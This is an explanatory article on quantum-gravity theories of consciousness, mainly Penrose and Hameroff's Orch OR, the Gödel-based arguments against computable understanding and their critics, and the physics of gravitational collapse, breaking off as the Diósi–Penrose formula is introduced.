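# Planck-scale physics and the mind: quantum-gravity theories of consciousness and what they imply for AGI

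## The claim, the scales involved and the physics it uses

According to quantum-gravity theories of consciousness, conscious experience, or the human capacity to understand, depends on physical events at the level where quantum mechanics and gravity meet. That level is far below the nerve cells and chemical signals that neuroscientists usually use to explain the mind. The best known theory is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, developed by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. They propose that quantum states form inside microtubules, the protein tubes that give a cell its shape, and that gravity abruptly ends each state. Each ending, they say, is a moment of consciousness. Penrose also argues that human understanding involves something no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, no computer program could have human understanding, however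 fast the computer.

### History and standing

Penrose set out the logical side of the theory in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he argued, chiefly from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, that understanding is not the product of any algorithm. The earlier book gave only a tentative rule for when gravity would act and did not propose where in the brain it would matter. After reading it, Hameroff suggested microtubules, which he had spent the 1980s modelling as information processors. The two published Orch OR in the mid-1990s, with a better-founded rule that the physicist Lajos Diósi had reached earlier by a related route. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose answered their critics and revised parts of the biology. Penrose has not changed his mind since, and in *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation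 that the physics institute FQxI posted in November 2026, he explains why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

Few people who study consciousness agree with him. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state of consciousness science* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) asked 166 researchers who had attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019 to rate ten kinds of theory. Of these, 14.3% rated quantum theories as promising and 53.9% as not promising. By comparison, 58% found global workspace theory promising, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) put a similar question to people at two conferences in 2025. Of 247 respondents, 26 (11%) ticked quantum theories, including four of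 the 77 neuroscientists, while 39% ticked global workspace. Neither survey named Orch OR, and the respondents in both were volunteers. It is hard to infer a trend, because the later survey used tick boxes instead of a five-point scale, and Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers give the earlier result as 9%, not the published 14.3%. A fair reading is that a stable minority of about a tenth of respondents find quantum theories promising.

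Reviews of the field often omit quantum theories. *Theories of consciousness* (Seth and Bayne, 2022), for example, covers only neuroscientific theories consistent with known physics. No rival theory has won general acceptance, though. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness and describes a sense of "uneasy stasis". Orch OR's low standing therefore has to rest on the theory's own physics and biology, since there is no proven alternative.

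In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026), two philosophers at Xiamen University, examine Orch OR and two other quantum programmes. They ask whether the physics could survive in warm, wet tissue, whether it would explain experience if it did, and whether an experiment could distinguish it from a classical alternative. They consider Orch OR's testability a major strength, but call it highly uncertain whether neurons meet the theory's conditions for collapse. They also find no adequate rule that leads from a quantum event to a particular experience, such as the redness of red.

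### Four claims that need separate evidence

Both defenders and critics tend to treat the theory as a single proposition. It contains at least four:

1. Human understanding is not computable.
2. Quantum states collapse through gravity, whether or not anyone observes them.
3. Microtubules in neurons use such collapses, which produce conscious moments and influence what the neurons do.
4. Digital machines therefore lack something that minds have.

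These are much looser from one another than the usual presentation suggests, and a reader can reasonably accept one while rejecting the next.

Diósi proposed gravitational collapse as physics, with no theory of mind attached, and Hameroff and Penrose themselves say that quantum mechanics needs repair "irrespective of the issue of its relevance to consciousness". Confirming gravitational collapse in a laboratory would show nothing about computability, because in the present form of the proposal the moment of each collapse is random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. Understanding could also be non-computable even if gravity did not cause collapse. Whatever makes it non-computable might then lie in some other undiscovered physics or, for a dualist, outside physics.

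Even if both of these claims are true, microtubules might only hold up the cell and carry cargo along it, while the brain uses collapse somewhere else or not at all. If gravity never collapses a quantum state, microtubules cannot use such collapses, but they could still host ordinary quantum effects that alter the firing of neurons. Finding such effects would be a considerable discovery in biology, but it would not prove Orch OR.

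The conclusion about machines follows directly from the non-computability of understanding, because a digital computer only runs algorithms. It requires no claims about gravity or cell biology. It could also be true for reasons unrelated to Penrose's. A third of the respondents to a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers favoured biological theories of consciousness, and according to some of these only living things have experiences. The conclusion could be false even if microtubules use gravitational collapse. If the collapses contribute only random choices to a neuron's work, a computer with a random-number generator can match that contribution.

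Consciousness, in this literature, means subjective experience. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers told their respondents that an animal or a machine is conscious if its existence feels like anything at all from the inside. Intelligence is what a system can do, such as solve problems, learn and plan. Seth and Bayne draw a related distinction within consciousness, between its experiential character and its functions. Seeing a coffee cup feels a certain way, and it also enables a person to reach for the cup, remember it and talk about it. They think the character and functions are very likely connected, but a theory may explain one without explaining the other.

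The difference between ability and experience matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A machine might meet this definition without feeling anything, just as an animal can feel pain without being able to do mathematics. Orch OR makes claims about both. The argument from Gödel's theorem concerns an ability, while Hameroff's evidence from anaesthesia concerns experience. Penrose links them by treating understanding as an aspect of consciousness. For anyone who rejects that link, an anaesthetic's action on microtubules has no bearing on what a computer can achieve.

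### From the neuron to the Planck length

The theory spans an enormous range of sizes. The figures below are typical values.

| Object | Size in metres | Times larger than the next |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron (cell body) | about 10⁻⁵ | 400 |
| Microtubule (width) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ (25 nm) | 3 |
| Tubulin, the protein unit of a microtubule (length) | 8 × 10⁻⁹ (8 nm) | 80 |
| Atom | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| Atomic nucleus | a few × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
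| Planck length | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | |

A neuron is a little over nine powers of ten larger than an atomic nucleus, which is about twenty powers of ten larger than the Planck length. If the Planck length were enlarged to the size of an atom, a nucleus enlarged by the same factor would be some 30 million kilometres across.

The Planck length comes from three constants of nature: ħ, which sets the size of quantum effects, G, which sets the strength of gravity, and c, the speed of light. Only one combination of them gives a length, apart from plain numerical factors, and the same holds for a time and a mass:

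- Planck length: √(ħG/c³) = 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m
- Planck time: √(ħG/c⁵) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ s
- Planck mass: √(ħc/G) = 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kg

Physicists expect gravity and quantum effects to be equally important at the Planck scale because the two lengths that characterize a mass are equal there. Any mass m has a quantum length, ħ/(mc), which is roughly the smallest region in which one can confine it before the energy needed starts to create new particles. Its gravitational length, Gm/c², is roughly the size to which one would have to squeeze it to make a black hole. As the mass increases, the quantum length shrinks and the gravitational length grows. For an electron, the quantum length is 4 × 10⁻¹³ m and the gravitational length is 7 × 10⁻⁵⁸ m, so gravity is negligible. The two lengths are equal when m = √(ħc/G), which is the Planck mass, and their shared value is the Planck length.

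The Planck mass is about 22 micrograms, the mass of a visible speck of dust a quarter of a millimetre across. The equivalent energy, by E = mc², is about that of a full tank of petrol. No one has come close to packing that much mass into a Planck length, but because the mass itself is ordinary, a quantum theory of gravity need not concern only extremely small things. Though light by everyday standards, a speck of dust is immensely heavy for something in a quantum state, and Penrose looks for the effect of gravity at scales between molecules and specks. One tubulin weighs about 2 × 10⁻²² kg, so a Planck mass equals about 10¹⁴ tubulins, the number in about a hundred thousand neurons at 10⁹ tubulins per neuron.

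In Orch OR, Hameroff and Penrose consider shifts of atomic nuclei by a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), about the diameter of a nucleus. The theory does not require any part of the brain to be as small as the Planck length, or to move by so short a distance. The Planck scale enters because mass curves space and time. A nucleus in two places at once would produce two slightly different curvatures at once, and Hameroff and Penrose measure the difference between them in Planck units.

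### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

In everyday physics a particle is either on the left or on the right. In quantum mechanics it can also be in a superposition, a state that combines the two. Physicists write it as

ψ = a |left⟩ + b |right⟩

where a and b are complex numbers that give the weight of each alternative. An observer who looks for the particle finds it on the left with probability |a|² and on the right with probability |b|². It is tempting to think that the particle was in one of the places all along and that the observer simply did not know which. Experiments make that hard to maintain. When physicists send particles one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, the hits on a screen behind it build up into stripes that do not appear when only one slit is open. This effect, interference, depends on both alternatives being present together.

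Two rules govern such states, and they fit together badly. As long as nobody measures anything, the state changes smoothly and predictably according to the Schrödinger equation. At a measurement it jumps at random to one definite alternative. The jump is the collapse of the state, or its reduction. The trouble is that a measuring device consists of atoms too, so the Schrödinger equation ought to apply to it as well. Apply it, and the device joins the superposition:

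a |left⟩|pointer at L⟩ + b |right⟩|pointer at R⟩

The equation never removes either of the two terms, yet everyone who looks at the pointer sees it in a single position. This is called the measurement problem. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated it with a cat that lives or dies depending on whether one atom decays. According to his own equation, the cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead.

Physicists disagree about how to resolve this. On the Copenhagen view of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, the quantum state is a device for calculating probabilities, and its collapse only reflects what an observer has learnt. Hugh Everett kept the equation and dropped the collapse, so that both outcomes occur, each in its own branch of the world. Others hold that collapse is a real physical event, called objective reduction, that doesn't require an observer. This view changes quantum mechanics, so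 experiments can in principle test it. Penrose takes this view and proposes that gravity causes the collapse, with superpositions that involve larger displacements of mass collapsing sooner.

In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, the collapse happens by itself and brings with it a tiny element of experience, which amounts to actual consciousness only when the brain has organised the quantum state beforehand. This reverses the physicist Eugene Wigner's earlier suggestion that a conscious observer causes the collapse. Under the classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness*, Orch OR is one of the approaches that treat consciousness as a product of quantum processes in the brain. Others use quantum concepts without referring to the brain, or take matter and consciousness to be two aspects of one reality.

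Decoherence is easy to confuse with collapse. Air molecules and light usually bounce off a particle in a superposition, and they bounce differently depending on where it is, so the surroundings soon carry a record of its position. If the particle is in a superposition of being on the left and on the right, the strength of any interference is proportional to the overlap between the two corresponding states of the surroundings. The overlap starts at one and falls towards zero as the record builds up. The particle then behaves, in any practical test on it alone, as if it were in one place or the other.

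Decoherence is part of standard quantum mechanics, and nobody disputes that it happens. It leaves both alternatives in the equation, now entangled with billions of molecules, so Hameroff and Penrose object that it doesn't solve the measurement problem. Decoherence still threatens their theory, because a superposition in a microtubule has to stay isolated from its surroundings until gravity collapses it. Otherwise the environment becomes part of the state and makes the outcome random, which would mask any non-computable influence on the choice.

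### Computable and non-computable

A problem is computable if some algorithm, a finite list of mechanical steps, gives the right answer in every case after a finite time. The algorithm can use any finite amount of time and memory, even if it takes billions of years to finish.

The standard example of a non-computable problem is the halting problem, which Alan Turing analysed in 1936. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. For example, a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, will halt only if such a number exists. Turing's reasoning shows that no single program can give the correct answer in every case. Suppose a program H could. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P halts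 when given its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as described.

The result is only that no single method works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and for any finite collection of programs, some algorithm gives all the right answers, even if it just reads them from a table. A finite record of a person's correct answers therefore could not show by itself that the person was doing something non-computable.

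Randomness and quantum computing do not get around Turing's result either. If a machine can reliably solve a problem by tossing coins, another machine can solve it without them by working through all the possible tosses. Quantum computers solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer can simulate them, given enough time and memory, so they do not expand the range of computable problems. Penrose therefore cannot rely on existing quantum mechanics and needs a new law of collapse whose outcomes no algorithm could generate. His reason for thinking that nature contains such a law is an argument about human mathematicians, based on Gödel's theorem, which is closely related to Turing's.

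## The argument from Gödel's theorem that understanding is not computable

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. Penrose has since offered two versions of the argument. Lucas's argument and Penrose's first version share a gap that Gödel had noticed. Penrose designed his second version to avoid this gap, but it has a subtler problem. Even if one version succeeded, it would take several more steps to get from the abilities of mathematicians to the physics of gravity.

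### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of an exact language, axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, all definite enough for a machine to check whether a proof is correct. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and proof by induction. A machine that can check proofs can also list every theorem of the system by trying all possible proofs in turn. Logicians can also recast any program that prints statements as a formal system, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on programs.

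Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. For any formal system F that contains Peano arithmetic, he could then construct an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that is true if and only if F does not prove it. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, states the first incompleteness theorem in two parts:

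- If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F does not prove G(F).
- If F is ω-consistent, then F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.

The second condition is stronger. An ω-consistent system never proves that some natural number has a property while also proving that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every natural number.

Lucas and Penrose need only the part about consistency. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, because F can verify any particular calculation with code numbers. This would prove the negation of G(F), so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G(F), which is the condition for G(F) to be true.

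This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside Peano arithmetic, so F itself can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

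1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. These correspond to the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the statements that the machine can produce as true correspond to the theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, Gödel's procedure yields a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
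4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the human mind.
5. The same holds for every machine that anyone could propose, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. A mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine, names a machine, and Lucas finds the formula that defeats it. The mechanist can add that formula to the axioms, but the enlarged machine has a Gödel formula of its own. A routine that keeps adding such formulas forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule has to generate them, and Gödel's procedure applies to the machine together with that rule. Turing had objected in 1950 that a human can win against only one machine at a time. Lucas reasonably answered that one is enough, since the mechanist has to name a single machine equivalent to the mind.

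The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that much itself. To do better, the human has to know that the machine is consistent. A human could plausibly know this about Peano arithmetic, but a machine that matched a whole human mind might be as complicated as a brain.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to illustrate the difficulty. Peano arithmetic with the hypothesis added as an axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether this system was consistent. The construction works with any open problem of the same logical form. Someone who could judge the consistency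 of every formal system could therefore solve all such problems, which no algorithm can do. Anyone who starts by assuming that human minds have this ability has assumed the conclusion.

Lucas uses the mechanist's own claim to argue that the machine is consistent. If the machine is equivalent to a human mind, and human minds are consistent, then the machine must be consistent too. His argument then depends on whether we can know that we are consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that human beings are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel formula, so Gödel's theorem does not limit it. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

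That is a good answer to the crude form of the suggestion. But Lucas admits that an inconsistency could be so deep that no one has noticed it, as happened in early set theory. He says we would root it out if we found it. But being resolved to correct contradictions doesn't mean we know that none remain, and a machine could follow the same policy. A machine could also treat its own consistency as a well-supported working assumption, which Gödel's second theorem does not rule out. Lucas points out that the theorem applies to machines, so a non-mechanical mind could still affirm its own consistency on informal grounds. This is true, but whether the mind is non-mechanical is the question in dispute.

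### Penrose's first version and Gödel's disjunction

Penrose states his first argument directly in terms of computations. He numbers all the programs that take a single number as input and writes C_q(n) for the q-th program running on n.

1. Let A be a program that takes q and n as input and tries to establish that C_q(n) never halts. If it succeeds, it halts. Suppose that mathematicians know A to be sound, meaning that A halts only when C_q(n) really never does.
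2. Give A the same number twice. The computation A(n, n) depends on just one number, so it is somewhere in the list, say as C_k(n).
3. Now let n be k. Then A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
4. If this computation halted, then by the soundness of A it would not halt. So it never halts.
5. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow this reasoning. They then know that C_k(k) never halts, although A can never establish it. So A does not capture everything that they can know.

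Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not ascertain truth using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine reviews of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) observes that none of the reviewers disputed this. This conclusion still allows that our reasoning follows a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound.

Gödel had drawn attention to this possibility in a 1951 lecture, which Koellner reconstructs. Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for us, or both. These problems concern equations in whole numbers, and "absolutely" means that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them.

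If some machine proves exactly what humans can in principle prove, and whatever humans can prove is true, then the machine is sound, and by Gödel's theorem there is an arithmetical truth it does not prove. Since its theorems are the same as ours, we cannot prove that truth either, and we cannot refute it because it is true. Gödel believed that minds surpass machines and that no mathematical question lies beyond human reason. But he did not think he could prove either belief, and he allowed that the mind might be a machine unable to understand its own functioning completely. Feferman also quotes the logician George Boolos's caution that it is far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

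Koellner examined whether some cleverer argument from the same materials could close the gap. He worked in a formal theory called EAT, which has axioms for what a machine can prove, what an idealised human mind can prove, and what is true. The axioms are generous to Penrose. The idealised mind makes no mistakes and knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had already worked out which forms of the claim that the mind is a machine are compatible with the axioms:

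| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind proves | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does so | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to do so | No (Reinhardt) |

A mind could know that it is a machine without being able to know which machine it is, just as a lottery player can know that some ticket will win without knowing which one. Since the axioms are compatible with the mind being a machine, nobody can use them to prove that it isn't.

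Penrose nevertheless finds it barely credible that mathematicians rely on an algorithm whose soundness they cannot recognise. In *Shadows* he argued that such an algorithm would consist of axioms and rules, and that people who used it would see that each axiom is true and each rule valid. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that this describes the systems in logic textbooks, not brains. A simulated brain or a neural network takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". One can convert it into axioms and rules with the same theorems, but the rules may be as opaque as the network was. Examining our own brains would not help Penrose either, because a machine can consistently discover from outside evidence that it is consistent. A contradiction arises only if it can prove this from its own resources.

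In reply, Penrose grants that an algorithm of this kind is logically possible, but asks how it could have come about. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which never mattered to our ancestors' survival. He argues that natural selection could have favoured a general capacity to understand, but could hardly have favoured such a specialised algorithm. This is a reasonable objection to a special-purpose algorithm for advanced mathematics, but it doesn't count against a general-purpose one that people later applied to mathematics, unless one already assumes that general understanding is not algorithmic.

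Penrose also considers robots that learn mathematics. He argues that however complicated the robots became, their builders would know the procedures that produced them, such as neural network training, and could in principle work out the formal system that matches their mathematics. But the builders could know which system a robot embodies without knowing that the system is sound. To establish soundness, Penrose has the robots reason about themselves.

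### Penrose's second version

This reasoning contains a separate argument, which most reviewers of *Shadows* overlooked. A mathematician supposes that she is the system F and works out what would follow, so no one has to inspect the system and judge it sound. "I am F" is shorthand for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that is in principle accessible to human beings".

1. Suppose that I am F.
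2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is then true and F′ does not prove it.
5. By pure reasoning, I have now established the statement "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". If I am F, then F proves everything that I can establish, including this statement.
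6. F′ therefore proves it too. Since F′ also has "I am F" as an axiom, it proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F. Nothing depended on the choice of F, so I am not any formal system.

Chalmers presents the argument with the premise "I know that I am F". This version would show only that nobody could ever discover which system they are, though Chalmers thinks even this would threaten AI. Penrose replies that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F". He concludes that we are not any system we could come to know, whether or not we would ever believe we were that system.

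In the first printings of *Shadows*, Penrose stated this argument with the wrong sentence in place of G, one that expresses ω-consistency. Feferman pointed out that this sentence has a more complicated logical form than Penrose had claimed. He also found that Penrose used "sound" in two senses, sometimes for truth about halting and sometimes for truth about all of arithmetic, and that Penrose was mistaken to think that adding G(F) to a consistent system always leaves it consistent. For example, let F be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". F is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. But adding G(F), which is equivalent to the consistency of F, lets the system prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This contradicts the false axiom, so the new system is inconsistent even though G(F) is true. Feferman did not think that these errors by themselves defeated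 Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections.

For Chalmers, the real trouble is in step 2, where the mathematician relies on her own soundness. He shows, with an argument that he credits largely to Daryl McCullough, that such reliance leads to a contradiction by itself. Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A", where a belief is a settled result of its reasoning. Besides ordinary arithmetic, he assumes that:

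- whenever the reasoner establishes A, it can also establish B(A);
- it knows that it believes the consequences of its beliefs;
- it knows that if it believes A, it also believes B(A);
- it has established that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's construction gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it does not believe S. It would also believe that it does believe S, and so would believe a contradiction. The reasoner can follow this argument and has established that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S and therefore believes a contradiction.

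Penrose blames his contradiction on the supposition "I am F", but a similar contradiction arises without that supposition for any reasoner that is certain of its own soundness, whether or not it is a machine. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but cannot know it with the unassailable certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

Penrose answers that the reasoner runs into difficulty because it is allowed to judge statements of every kind. He restricts its official output to statements that a particular computation never halts. An oracle could judge every such statement correctly, and privately know that its verdicts are always correct, without contradiction, because the sentence S is not a statement of this kind and so never appears among its verdicts.

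The oracle is a fair example, but the restriction undermines Penrose's own argument. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that two transitions fail if the assumptions about human provability cover only arithmetical statements. The transition in step 5 fails because the statement "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" refers to everything that human beings can prove, so it is not a statement of arithmetic, let alone one about a single computation. The transition in step 3 fails because soundness about halting is equivalent to mere consistency, as Feferman notes, and a consistent F may become inconsistent when "I am F" is added to its axioms. Without the restriction, Penrose must assume that whatever human beings can prove is true and that human beings can prove whatever he establishes along the way. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown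 in the early 1960s that these unrestricted assumptions contradict each other. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, likewise finds that the premises are inconsistent if the argument relies, as it seems to, on an unrestricted notion of truth.

Gödel had hoped that a proper solution to paradoxes of this sort would yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examined Penrose's argument in a system called DTK, which has unrestricted notions of truth and provability but avoids the paradoxes. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is again a theorem, and Penrose's argument is invalid. Neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted there, even with stronger axioms for what human beings can prove.

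Corradini and Galvan are more sympathetic to Penrose. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), they argue that the two steps Koellner rejects are legitimate if one interprets the formulas as arithmetical, though they still find the argument partly inconclusive. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they show that a formal system that matched the human mind on all of arithmetic would miss some statement outside arithmetic that humans can know. They add that this difference does not make the mind superior, because a machine might prove arithmetical statements that are inaccessible to us, in which case we could not know that the machine was consistent. Penrose needs a stronger result, that humans have a mathematical ability no machine can match.

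Penrose does not regard the second version as his main reason for believing that understanding is not computable. He recalls that the simple argument changed his mind when he attended a logic course as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53, and he finds the ways around it possible but implausible. Feferman also considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument does not strengthen his conviction. His reason is that mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, not by searching through all the possibilities.

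### From non-computable understanding to new physics

Suppose that Penrose is right about mathematicians. His route from there to gravity has roughly these steps:

1. Human mathematical understanding is not computable.
2. It results from the physical activity of the brain.
3. If all the laws behind that activity were computable, a computer could simulate it and so reproduce the understanding. At least one of the laws must therefore be non-computable.
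4. The known laws of physics are computable, apart from an element of pure chance.
5. The brain must therefore depend on an undiscovered law.
6. Known physics is incomplete where quantum states collapse, so that is where the undiscovered law belongs.
7. Gravity causes the collapse.

Penrose reaches this conclusion by elimination. Nobody has observed a non-computable process in nature, and he has no theory from which to derive one. The conclusion is therefore only as secure as his grounds for excluding the several alternatives.

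Actual mathematicians may be computable even if ideal ones are not. When critics object that mathematicians make mistakes, Penrose answers that mistakes are correctable and that he is concerned with what people can see in principle. This answer protects the logic of his argument but weakens its link to physics, because physical laws govern actual mathematicians. Penrose concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" to suppose that people are computable while the ideal they strive for is not, but he says it would then be puzzling how they manage to approach it. However, ordinary programs also approach non-computable ideals. A program can correctly identify many computations that never halt, although no program can identify them all.

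In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) left the Gödel argument itself aside and questioned what it could reveal about physics. Penrose reports his objection as follows: some program could reproduce the finite output of a person's lifetime, so non-computability would have no observable consequences. Penrose replies that the program would need a table of stored answers exponentially larger than anything in the person, and that whoever compiled it would need understanding to get the answers right. He adds that finite data never strictly establish any physical theory. Physicists regard Newton's mechanics as deterministic because determinism follows from its equations, which they have tested in other ways. Penrose expects non-computability to gain acceptance the same way. This is a sensible account of how evidence could arrive, but it requires a theory with a non-computable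 law, and Penrose admits that nobody has found one.

Gödel would have rejected the second step. He thought the brain appeared to be a finite machine, so he concluded that if minds surpass machines, the mind's workings cannot be reduced to the brain's. Penrose rules this out because he is committed to a scientific account of the mind. The logical argument alone gives no reason to prefer new physics to a non-physical mind.

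Known physics is also hard to rule out as a source of noncomputable behavior. Its equations describe continuous quantities, which a digital computer can only approximate. A brain might in principle use a quantity whose infinite decimal expansion no program could generate. Random thermal motion in warm tissue would swamp all but the first few digits, which makes this unlikely in practice but not logically impossible.

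A non-computable law might not be enough for Penrose, either. Turing introduced the O-machine in his 1938 doctoral thesis, as Copeland recounts in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. It is an ordinary machine with an added "oracle" that could, for example, report correctly whether any ordinary program halts. A brain that worked like this would be a non-computable mechanism. But Gödel's construction applies to O-machines too, because none of them can decide, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it halts. The same problem arises for machines with a more powerful oracle. Penrose accepts that his missing theory must therefore lie beyond a vast hierarchy of oracles, in what he calls "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic".

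This ought to worry him more than it does. If the argument works against every mechanism definite enough for Gödel's construction, computable or not, then it counts against almost any precise law a physicist might propose. Chalmers's diagnosis would explain why. If the contradiction comes from a reasoner's certainty about its own soundness, changing the reasoner's physics will not remove it.

Chalmers also separates three questions that Penrose tends to treat as one: what it takes to simulate the brain's activity, to produce conscious experience, and to explain that experience. The argument from Gödel's theorem is about simulation. A non-computable process in microtubules might account for some human behaviour, but Chalmers sees no more reason for it to give rise to experience than for a computation to do so. Penrose answers that the new theory may be so unlike present physics that the mind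 will seem less foreign to it, but he does not claim that physics alone will solve the mystery.

Penrose locates the non-computable physics in quantum collapse. He has an independent reason to expect new physics there, because the two rules of quantum mechanics fit together so badly, and he hopes that one discovery will explain both collapse and understanding. It might not, because the claim that collapse needs new physics doesn't imply that understanding needs non-computable physics, or vice versa. He describes his reasons for expecting a non-computable theory of quantum gravity as "admittedly far from conclusive".

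In his 1996 reply, Penrose says non-computability would enter mainly in which of a superposition's alternatives survives collapse, rather than in when the collapse happens. A single such choice, made across thousands of neurons at once, could change the strengths of many synapses together. But the choice is random in the mathematical proposal he considers extremely close to his own, which Diósi put forward and Ghirardi, Grassi and Rimini modified. The non-computable rule is an addition to that proposal, and nobody has written an equation for it.

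## How gravity is supposed to collapse a quantum state

Penrose estimated how long a superposition lasts before gravity collapses it. Physicists call this estimate the Diósi–Penrose criterion because Diósi had reached it earlier. The formula is short and easy to use, but several steps in the argument for it are guesses about a theory that does not exist yet.

### Two spacetimes in one state

According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a rock in a superposition of two places also puts spacetime into a superposition of two slightly different shapes. The conventional view is that a quantum theory of gravity, such as string theory, will handle this like any other superposition. Penrose instead expects quantum mechanics to fail here, because the Schrödinger equation describes how a state changes over time, and two different spacetimes have no common time in which the state could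 change.

Comparing the two spacetimes requires matching each point of one to a point of the other, and general relativity provides no unique way to do that. *A clock containing a massive object in a superposition of states* (2014) illustrates the problem with an imaginary clock that contains a heavy object in a superposition of two sizes. The object's mass is the same in both alternatives, but time passes more slowly for the smaller version. The clock therefore has no single rate, and the times shown in its two alternatives grow further apart.

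Howl, Penrose and Fuentes (2018), in *Exploring the unification of quantum theory and general relativity*, derive the criterion from the principle of equivalence, according to which someone in free fall feels no gravity. Consider a particle of mass m in a uniform gravitational field, where everything falls with acceleration **a**. A physicist at a laboratory bench can describe the particle by including gravity as a force. A physicist who falls alongside it can leave gravity out. Their wavefunctions, ψ at the bench and Ψ in free fall, differ only by a phase factor, which does not affect the probability of finding the particle in any given place:

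Ψ = exp[(im/ħ)(t³a²/6 − t **r**·**a**)] ψ

Here **r** is the position and t the time. Quantum field theory defines empty space by sorting waves into positive and negative frequencies. The term proportional to t leaves this sorting unchanged, but the t³ term alters it, so the two physicists disagree about what empty space is. Their disagreement makes no difference as long as everyone uses the same description.

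If a rock is in two places at once, no single free-fall description works. The acceleration near the rock is **a** in one alternative and **a′** in the other, so each needs its own free-fall description, and the two have incompatible versions of empty space. Howl and colleagues suppose that this conflict does not cause problems immediately. They measure it at each point by (**a** − **a′**)² and add this up over all of space. They then use Newton's law of gravity to turn the total into an energy that depends only on the arrangement of the mass. Penrose singles out gravity because electromagnetism has no principle of equivalence, so electric fields create no such conflict.

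### The Diósi–Penrose criterion

Write μ₁(x) and μ₂(x) for the density of mass at a point x in the two alternatives. The gravitational self-energy of the difference between them is

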